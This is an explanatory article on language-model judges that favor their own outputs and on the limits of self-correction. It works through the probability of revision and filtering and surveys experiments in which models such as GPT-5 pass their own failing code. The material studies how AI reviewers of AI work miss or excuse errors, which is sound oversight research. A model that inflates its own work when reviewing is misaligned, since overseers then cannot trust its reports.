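# Self-preference bias and the limits of intrinsic self-correction in language models

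## What self-preference and self-correction mean

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency, when judging text, to rate its own writing above the writing of others. Intrinsic self-correction is a model's attempt to find and fix errors in its own answer without outside information. Researchers mostly study the two separately, but both matter when deciding how far to trust a model's approval of text written by itself or a closely related model.

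Suppose a language model tests a new way of training chatbots and writes a report saying the method cuts the share of false statements from 12% to 9%. A second copy of the same model then reads the report in a fresh session (a new conversation without the history that produced the work) and approves it.

A reviewer may approve a result because the result is correct, as a reviewer should. If the writer is good, most approvals will be for this reason.

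Suppose the result is wrong because the writer tried twenty versions of the method, kept the one that scored best on the test questions, and reported that score. Part of the improvement is then luck. The reviewer may overlook this because it favors its own work, in which case it would have flagged the same flaw in a write-up from another developer's model. Or it may fail to recognize the flaw, as the writer did, and would overlook it in any paper.

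In every case, the record shows only one approval. Someone has to check the result independently to learn whether it is right, for example by running the method on new questions. Testing for favoritism requires showing the reviewer the same flaw in another writer's work. The explanation matters because the remedies differ. A reviewer model from another company has no work of its own to favor here, but it may still miss the flaw if both models learned the same bad habit from the same published papers.

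### How a model acts as a judge

A judge is a language model prompted to score text, compare texts, or decide whether to accept a text. The model that produced the text is the generator. The same model can play both roles, since only the prompt changes. Judging prompts come in three common formats.

In pairwise comparison, a judge model is given a question and two responses, A and B, and chooses the better one. Some versions allow a tie. The verdict often depends on which response comes first. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare summaries of news articles in both orders. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. An experimenter who always put the judge's own text first could therefore mistake a preference for the first response for self-preference.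 Experimenters usually guard against this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the judge assigned to its own text, rather than its choices. A judge that assigns 0.8 to its own summary in one order and 0.5 in the other gets 0.65, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

In scoring, the judge sees a single response and returns a number. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, while the prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) calls for a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Here too, a researcher can use the probabilities the judge assigns to possible scores instead of the single number it prints. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 4 and 0.5 to a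 score of 5, the weighted score is 4.5, which captures small differences that whole numbers miss. The prompt may also include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge is unreliable.

It isn't settled which of these two formats works better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that models agree more closely with people in pairwise comparison than in scoring. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading open-text legal answers, describes a GPT-5.4 grader that followed attorneys' rankings better with pairwise judgments than with a rubric. It also describes a study of US exams in which the two methods performed equally well once the pairwise judge had the rubric too.

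With a yes-or-no rubric, the judge answers a separate question for each requirement, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. For the chatbot experiment, the judge might check whether the writer reported results on questions that weren't used to choose the method. Narrow questions leave less room for taste, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that grading against fixed criteria affects three known faults of pairwise judges: sensitivity to answer order, a preference for long answers, and a preference for their own text.

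A rubric doesn't ensure that a judge model notices what matters. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a judge model graded three model-written legal judgments from the exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. The judge model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

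A judge with self-preference picks its own text too often in pairwise comparison and gives it too many points in scoring. With a yes-or-no rubric, it marks requirements as met in its own work that it would mark as unmet in someone else's.

### How a model critiques and revises its own answer

In self-correction, the model also changes its work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard procedure, which has three prompts. The experimenter first prompts the model to answer a question, then to review its answer and write feedback, and finally to answer the original question again with the feedback included. One of the paper's review prompts reads "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." The experimenter can repeat the second and third prompts any number of times.

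What a model can learn from feedback depends on where the feedback comes from. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a retrieved document, or a comment from a different model or a person. It often comes from a deterministic checker, a program that uses fixed rules to check whether an output meets a requirement. If a model writes a function, runs it against tests and reads the error message, it gets information that it couldn't have got from rereading its code or from a request to look again.

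A second copy of the same model is a borderline case. It may read the work differently in a fresh session, but it has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and so has no information that the first copy lacked. Its review is best counted as internal unless the copy also runs the code or looks something up.

External feedback can also enter an experiment unnoticed. Suppose an experimenter lets a model revise its answers to math problems, and stops each time the answer matches the key. The model never sees the key, but it gets to revise only its wrong answers, so accuracy can rise but can't fall. Outside an experiment nobody has the key, and the model must decide for itself whether to keep its answer. If it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it may well replace right answers with wrong ones.

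### The terms, with examples

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than others' outputs. For example, a judge might give its own summaries an average of 4.5 out of 5 and everyone else's 4.0. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines the bias similarly, as models favoring their own responses when they serve as judges. The gap doesn't prove the scores are wrong, because the judge's summaries might be better. Panickssery and colleagues therefore add, in one of their formulations, the condition that human annotators consider the texts equal in quality.

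*Harmful self-preference* means favoring one's own output when an independent standard shows that output to be wrong or worse. For example, a model judging two solutions to an equation chooses its own answer, x = 7, over another model's correct answer, x = 5. This is easiest to establish when there is an answer key. Essays and advice have no key, so researchers have to rely on human opinion, which is noisier.

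Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the generator and the judge are the same underlying model. The word does not imply self-awareness in either "self-preference" or "self-correction". A model can prefer text it wrote without recognizing the text as its own. For example, it might write in short sentences and also rate short sentences highly. Removing the author's name would not reduce that kind of preference.

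*Shared errors* are mistakes that the generator and reviewer both tend to make, so the reviewer doesn't catch them, regardless of the text's source. For example, both may interpret a p-value of 0.04 as a 96% chance that the finding is true.

Shared errors are easy to confuse with harmful self-preference. In the equation example, a judge that mistakenly calculates x = 7 will prefer that answer no matter who gives it. Since it also writes x = 7 when asked to solve the problem, the results will show it picking its own wrong answer over another model's right one, even though it may not favor its own work. An answer key can't distinguish a shared error from self-preference. To do that, the experimenter has to keep the error fixed and vary who wrote it.

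In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without information from outside the model. For example, a model might multiply two six-digit numbers, reread its working without using a calculator, and change a digit.

A *model family* is one developer's line of models, usually with overlapping training data, methods or weights. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both belong to Anthropic's Claude family.

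*Lineage* is the descent of models from other models. One model descends from another if it was made by fine-tuning that model (training it further) or by training on its outputs. Two models also share lineage if they descend from a common base. For example, if a company fine-tunes Meta's Llama 2 on answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote, the new model descends from both. Models from different families can therefore be related, and a reviewer with a different brand name from the writer may be more closely related to it than it seems.

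### From the hopes of 2023 to the present

In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could improve and grade their own work. Methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion had a model comment on its own attempt and try again, and their inventors reported clear gains. Model judges looked just as promising, and far cheaper than human raters. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, work on the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena benchmarks found over 80% agreement between GPT-4's verdicts and human preferences.

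*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) traces reports of "self-enhancement bias" in language models used as judges back to 2023. It also describes work from 2024 that found the bias in several popular models and found that it grew when models refined their own text. Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text. Huang and colleagues found that models often did worse on reasoning problems after rechecking their answers without outside help.

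Those early results come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and models have changed greatly since. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. Many current systems are also reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and can check their work and backtrack as they go. Error rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to models of late 2026, although the definitions and experimental designs remain much more applicable.

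Self-preference and self-correction are pressing concerns now because models do a growing share of both the work and the reviewing at the leading laboratories. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the process at Anthropic in October 2026. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Before a change goes forward, a second agent reviews it in a fresh context. More agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. An automatic classifier determines from the risk of the change whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

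The arrangement seems to work for software. Between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. But every change also has to pass automated tests, and Anthropic's employees use it before the public does, so we can't tell from these figures how much the model reviewers contributed.

Reviewers have less evidence to check research against, since a conclusion about why a training run failed seldom comes with a set of tests. Anthropic has also used Claude to judge research. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, asked various Claude models for a next step, and had a separate Claude decide whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model in April 2026 won 64% of the time. The judge could see how each session had turned out, so it had more than its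 own preferences to go on. But it was also a Claude model, and the win rate alone doesn't show how much, if at all, this biased it toward the other Claude models.

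## What probability theory says about reviewing one's own work

A reviewing model can revise a piece of work or only accept or reject it. The two cases need different arithmetic because a model that revises can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a model that only accepts or rejects can at worst discard a right answer. Both calculations use only a few rates, which an experimenter can measure on questions with known answers.

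### When revision helps

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, gets a share a of them right, and then revises every answer. Let c be the chance that it spoils a right answer and w the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The right answers after revision are the ones that were right and survived, a(1 − c), plus the ones that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − a)w:

new accuracy = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

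Accuracy rises only if the repairs, (1 − a)w, outnumber the spoilings, ac. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

w/c > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. To avoid losing accuracy, a model that is right 90% of the time must be at least nine times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, because it has nine times as many right answers. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

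Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the formula for a single round an exact accounting identity. It holds for any set of questions, provided that the experimenter scores the same questions by the same standard before and after the round. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently reached the same threshold by treating self-correction as a process that moves between two states, correct and incorrect.

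*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for both a failure and a success. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got 35.0% of the multiple-choice questions right on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Revision spoiled right answers on 13.25% of all items and repaired wrong ones on 12.75%, which left 34.5% right. Dividing by the shares that were initially right and wrong gives c = 13.25/35, or 37.9%, and w = 12.75/65, or 19.6%. The ratio w/c is 0.52, just short of the 0.54 needed to break even. Revision switched 26% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the two accuracies alone don't show.

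The same model did far better on SAT puzzles, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. It started at 75.6%, repaired its answers to 17.9% of all puzzles, spoiled no correct answers, and finished at 93.6%. When c is zero, any repair raises accuracy, however high the starting accuracy.

Older experiments often reported only accuracies. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction on school math problems. Reitich calculated that GPT-4 spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired between 0 and 9 wrong ones, so its repair rate could have been anything from zero to 100%. In another run, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising right answers, and the total rose to 195. Since GPT-4 couldn't spoil any answers in that run, it must have repaired exactly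 four.

### What happens over many rounds

To say anything about repeated revision we need a further assumption, that c and w stay the same from round to round. Accuracy then stops moving when spoilings and repairs balance, that is, when ac = (1 − a)w. Solving for a gives the level that accuracy tends toward:

limit = w/(w + c)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by 1 − c − w. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH the limit is 34.1%, and the distance shrinks by more than half each time, so a second round would bring accuracy to about 34.3%.

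The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. If the BBEH rates also held for other batches of answers, one round of revision would lower accuracy from 80% to 54% in one batch and raise it from 20% to 28% in another. With more rounds, both would approach 34%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and found that the predicted curves fitted five rounds of actual self-correction well. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. The prompt "Are you sure?" moved the limit below the model's starting accuracy on school math problems, and accuracy fell toward that limit.

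The assumption of fixed rates is weakest where the forecast is highest. On the SAT puzzles c was zero, so the formula gives a limit of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 73% of its wrong answers in the first round, and the forecast requires it to repair 73% of the rest in the next. But the model has already failed once to repair those answers, so the remaining puzzles are probably harder. In the extreme case, a model always repairs half of its mistakes and never repairs the other half, so w is 50% in the first round and zero in every later round.

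The rates also change with the mix of questions. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels and used them to predict accuracy on sets of problems from a single level. The predictions were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points when one pair of rates was used for all levels, and by 3.8 points when the rates were estimated separately for each level.

They may also shift with the strength of the model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. In its data, slips in calculation, which a second look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. If that holds generally, w falls as the break-even ratio rises, and both changes make revision less likely to improve a strong model's answers.

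### What a filter lets through

For a reviewer that only accepts or rejects results, the rates that matter are the share of sound results it accepts and the share of wrong results it accepts, which is its false pass rate. Spoiling and repair rates don't apply to such a reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 research results, 30 of which are wrong, and accepts 90% of the sound ones, or 63 of 70. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 6 of its 69 accepted results are wrong, or 8.7%. If it shares the author's errors and therefore accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 18 of its 81 accepted results are wrong, or 22.2%.

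| Review | Sound results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Wrong share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| One reviewer, 20% false pass rate | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |
| One reviewer, 60% false pass rate | 63 | 18 | 22.2% |
| Two independent reviewers, 20% each, both must accept | 56.7 | 1.2 | 2.1% |
| One reviewer at 20% and an exact copy, both must accept | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |

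Adding an independent reviewer with the same error rates reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong to about 2.1%, because only 20% of the 6 remaining wrong results get past it. It also rejects another 6.3 sound results. A copy of the first reviewer that gives the same verdicts changes nothing.

Two reviewers are independent here if knowing that one accepted a wrong result doesn't change the probability that the other will accept it. Real pairs of reviewers usually lie somewhere between independence and duplication. If the added reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong results that the first accepted, 3.6 get through and the wrong share is 6.0%.

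The calculation doesn't depend on why the reviewer accepts a wrong result. Suppose one laboratory's reviewer passes 20% of other models' wrong results but 60% of its own, out of favoritism. Another laboratory's reviewer passes 60% of wrong results no matter which model wrote them, because it doesn't understand the flaw. If each reviews only its own model's work, the calculation gives 22.2% for both laboratories.

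But the remedies differ. The laboratory with the favoritism problem can bring in an equally competent reviewer from another model family and get back to 20%. If the favoritism depends on recognizing the author, disguising the text may also work. Disguise doesn't help the laboratory whose reviewer doesn't understand the flaw, and a new reviewer helps only if it lacks the same blind spot. That laboratory may need external feedback, such as a rerun of the experiment on new data. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for economic theory in which one model attacks another's claims, identifies a shared blind spot as the system's most dangerous failure, because a flawed lemma that both models accept would go undetected.

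A filter raises the accuracy of accepted work whenever it passes a larger share of sound results than of wrong ones. Unlike revision, this doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, but the starting accuracy does affect how much of the accepted work is wrong. If only 5 of the 100 results are sound, the reviewer with the 20% false pass rate accepts 4.5 sound results and 19 wrong ones, so 81% of what it accepts is wrong. *NOVA* (2026) applies this to automated discovery. As valid new findings become rarer, a fixed false pass rate means that invalid ones make up a growing share of what a system adds to its store of knowledge. If the system builds on that store, it reproduces the errors.

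More attempts don't solve this. Suppose a pipeline keeps generating until its reviewer accepts something, and each attempt has a 70% chance of being sound. With the better of the two reviewers, the accepted result is right 91.3% of the time, however many attempts it took. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that any filter that sometimes accepts wrong answers has such a ceiling, and gives an example of poor selection. When Llama 3 8B made many attempts at a set of competition math problems, at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer got only about 43% right. In practice, a result accepted after many attempts can even be less likely to be right, since a problem that needs many attempts is probably hard. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted math solutions and found more wrong ones among those that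 had taken more attempts.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Laboratories often average the scores of several reviewers, hoping that individual errors will cancel. Suppose each reviewer's score misses the true quality by an error with variance s², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

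s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

A panel of m fully independent reviewers would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers at r = 0.7 count as 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent reviewers. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand reviewers would count as fewer than 1.43. A correlation of 0.7 is plausible, since Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) estimated 0.66 to 0.71 for repeated samples from single MiniMax judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Using judges from different developers lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families counted as about two.

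The formula assumes that all reviewers have the same error variance and that every pair is equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that when the variances differ, the formula no longer gives the ratio of raw variances. The formula also uses the correlation between reviewers' errors, not between their verdicts, since two perfect reviewers always agree but make no errors. For accept-or-reject verdicts, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) computes the correlation separately for right and wrong items, because pooling them would make accurate reviewers look redundant.

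A formula for averages doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example of 100 results, suppose that 20 of the 30 wrong ones contain a subtle flaw that each reviewer misses 60% of the time, and that the other 10 are so obviously wrong that nobody accepts them. One reviewer accepts 12 wrong results and 63 sound ones, so 16% of what it accepts is wrong. With 25 reviewers voting by majority, that share rises to about 19.5%, and for a very large panel it approaches 22.2%. This happens because a large panel is almost certain to miss a flaw that each reviewer misses 60% of the time. A large panel also accepts nearly all the sound results, but this adds less because each reviewer already accepted 90% of them.

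Iyengar's general condition is that, when attempts are plentiful, majority voting lowers the accuracy of accepted work if it raises the pass rate for flawed work by a larger factor than the pass rate for sound work. Real model judges met this condition on one set of competition math problems, where a third of the wrong answers were passed by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

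If three of these reviewers must all accept, only 4.3 of the flawed results get through on average and the wrong share falls to 7.8%, but they also reject 19 sound results. Requiring unanimity works here because each reviewer still has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw, and if no reviewer can see it, unanimity is no better than a majority.

### When checking is easier than producing

How good these rates are depends largely on whether the reviewer finds it easier to recognize a right answer than to produce one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this difference the generation-verification gap and define it as the accuracy of a model's outputs after weighting them by a reviewer's scores, minus their accuracy before. The simplest weighting discards the outputs the reviewer rejects. In the example of the 100 results, this raises accuracy from 70% to 91.3% when the false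 pass rate is 20%, a gap of 21.3 points. When the false pass rate is 60%, the gap is 7.8 points.

A large gap is possible when a wrong answer breaks a rule that one can check without solving the problem. Filling in a sudoku grid takes search, but checking a full grid only means looking for repeated digits. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed solution to a SAT puzzle by substituting the values into the formula. That may be why Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT puzzles. But to check from memory who wrote an obscure novel, a model needs the same knowledge that it needed to answer. Song and colleagues tested models on a large set of such factual questions and found gaps of less than one percentage point, even for a model that answered 41% correctly.

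A model may be unable to check its own answers reliably even when the check is simple. On sudoku puzzles with four-by-four grids, only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested benefited from reviewing their own answers. Qwen 2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the smaller Qwen 2 models gained essentially nothing, apparently because they couldn't carry out the check reliably. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for puzzles about who is lying. A small model could use its own feedback to improve on puzzles with two or three people, but that feedback wasn't good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight.

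Some research claims are easier to check than others. A deterministic program can check a proof written in a formal language or code that has good tests. It is harder to check whether a training method caused an improvement, because the reviewer has to think of other explanations and rule them out, which is much of what the original researcher should have done. A model that failed to think of an explanation while writing may well fail again while reviewing.

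The evidence is mixed on whether the gap grows as models improve. Song and colleagues found that, under some scoring methods, larger models removed a larger share of their own errors than smaller ones. They tested base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, later tested 37 models and found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers. One explanation is that these models already check their work as they solve a problem, so the remaining errors are ones their own checking has missed. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

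Song and colleagues found that, with the reviewer held fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because a model that is right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point. They also suggest that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. A laboratory that upgrades the model writing its research but keeps the old reviewer can't assume that the reviewer's false pass rate still holds, and would have to measure it again on the new model's mistakes.

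## Experiments that measure whether judges favor their own outputs

The simplest test for self-preference is to have a model compare its own answers with other models' answers and count how often it chooses its own. If the answers are equally good, an unbiased judge should choose its own about half the time, and a win rate of 80% would be a sign of bias. But if the judge's answers are better in 80% of the comparisons, a perfect judge would also choose its own 80% of the time.

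A judge's win rate, or how often it ranks its own answer above another model's, can be a misleading measure of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer clinicians' questions and then rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of the comparisons, while Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, did so in only 18.8%. The panel as a whole also ranked Claude's answers first on average and Qwen's last, so the gap between their win rates doesn't measure bias alone. Both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, which means Qwen favored its own answers despite its low win rate.

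*Beyond the Surface* puts the problem in a formula:

probability that a judge chooses its own answer = σ(δ + b)

Suppose a judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better its answer is than the other one, b is its bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A judge with δ = 1 and b = 0 chooses its own answer 73% of the time, and so does a judge with δ = 0 and b = 1. The win rate depends only on the sum, so an experimenter can't estimate b without measuring δ or holding it fixed.

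### Questions with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers so that they could tell which answer was better. The tasks were competition math problems, multiple-choice factual questions, and programming problems checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, and could declare a tie. The experimenters ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the judge picked a different winner each time.

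Judges that were more accurate on the task chose their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 in all three subjects. On the math problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answer in 12% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-72B in 55%.

Most of this self-preference was justified. When only one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time for Qwen2.5-72B and 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models that solved more problems were also better at picking the right answer, so their preference for their own answers was largely what a fair judge would have shown.

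To measure harmful self-preference, Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on math and 73% on factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so 30% of the time on math. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answers more often. The pattern was weaker for code.

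The 86% may be misleading because it is an average that weights seven opponents equally. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against the five weaker opponents, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a much weaker one solves, so the 100% rates are based on few cases.

There is also a deeper problem: some of the 86% may come from shared errors, which an answer key can't distinguish from favoritism.

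### Reference judgments for open-ended text

Advice and translations have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* substitutes a vote of three models from other families (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses its own answer, minus the share in which the three reference models choose it.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The reference models gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5%, so Qwen's self-preference score is −2.2 points and, if anything, it underrated itself.LIama's judgments alone would make Qwen look slightly biased toward its own answers, because Llama gave them a win rate of only 50.0%.

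By this measure, small models are the most biased. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. This looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, partly because they counted only cases where the judge's own answer should lose. This score covers all cases, and strong models have fewer that they should lose.

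Another reason is that the score can also reflect a judge's inability to tell good answers from bad. Suppose a judge chooses at random, so it picks its own answer 50% of the time. If its answers are poor and the reference models pick them only 8% of the time, its bias score is 42 points, even though it doesn't favor its own answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's score is about what random choice would produce.

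Small bias scores are also uncertain because the reference, a vote by three models, is itself a matter of opinion. On 100 questions, human annotators agreed with the vote 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The humans gave Llama 3.1 70B a 63% win rate against a smaller model from the same family, and the reference models gave it 66%. A bias score of two or three points could therefore come from the reference rather than the judge.

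*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers that a benchmark judge has rated about equal in quality, then subtracts a baseline calculated without the judge's own answers. Scoring the answers cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. The method still relies on a model's opinion of which answers are equal in quality.

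### False passes on a judge's own failures

A judge may pass its own wrong work because it passes everyone's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each judge's false pass rate on its own outputs with its false pass rate on other models' outputs:

ratio = false pass rate on its own outputs / average false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

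A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. The comparison group excludes the judge's model family because judges may also favor models in their family, a possibility that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also investigates.

Twelve models served as both generators and judges, and the judges answered yes-or-no questions about single requirements. The experimenters used three benchmarks:

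- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas".
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. The judge reads a program and predicts whether it passes a given test. The experiment used 177 problems with 5,685 tests.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,600 criteria that people wrote. There is no answer key, so the experimenters used a majority vote of five large models from different families.

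On code, GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, the best of the twelve models, but its ratio was 20.15. It wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures.

The high accuracy and the high ratio are compatible because GPT-5's own programs seldom fail. Of the roughly 68,000 verdicts on the twelve models' programs, 337, or about one in 200, concerned GPT-5's failures. Catching them all would have raised its overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

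The ratio is so large mainly because the number at the bottom is so small. The rates behind the ratios give a different picture:

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
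| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 passed the same share of their own failures. Haiku's ratio is far lower because it was much worse at catching other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick has a lower ratio than GPT-oss-120B but a bigger difference in percentage points. A laboratory that wants to know how many errors a judge will miss should look at the rates. By this measure, GPT-5 reviewing its own work is about as safe as Claude Haiku reviewing its own, if the two models make the same number of mistakes.

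The practical effect also depends on how often the generator fails. Suppose GPT-5 reviews its own code on all 5,685 tests and correctly accepts everything that passes. It would accept 5,476 results, of which 128, or 2.3%, are wrong. A reviewer with a false pass rate of 1.9% would accept about six wrong results.

Another reviewer might not do that well, because GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than other models'. A weak model's program may crash at once, while GPT-5's may fail only on one unusual input. Pombal and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they grouped programs by how often the twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the harder groups, although GPT-5 passed none of its own failures in one of the easier groups. Then they compared GPT-5 with one comparably strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The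 ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B.

So difficulty explains much of the 20.15 ratio, but probably not all of it. These comparisons rest on 209 and 247 tests, and the 95% interval for the Claude comparison runs from 3.1 to 12.8. Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons, so the ratio could still be raised by shared errors, such as GPT-5 misreading a problem both as writer and as judge.

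The effects were much smaller on the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it was based on only 32 failures and is compatible with no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98. Even with such simple rules, some judges passed nearly all violations. Gemma 3 27B passed 95% of its own and 88% of unrelated models'. The ratio can't be far above 1 when a judge misses most violations regardless of which model wrote the output.

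On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, while the Claude models had ratios of 0.90 and 0.93 and the Llama 4 models 0.71 and 0.80. GPT-5 scored its own outputs about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. A difference of 4 points could change the order of leading models in a ranking. The reference vote included a model from each judge's family, which can hide bias shared by models in the same family. When the experimenters left the judge's family out of the vote, the ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5, but barely changed for the Claude and Llama models.

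On IFEval, the judges showed considerably more self-preference when comparing pairs of responses than when checking yes-or-no requirements or giving numerical scores. The experimenters left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of that test to save money.

Taking a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on code. The ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

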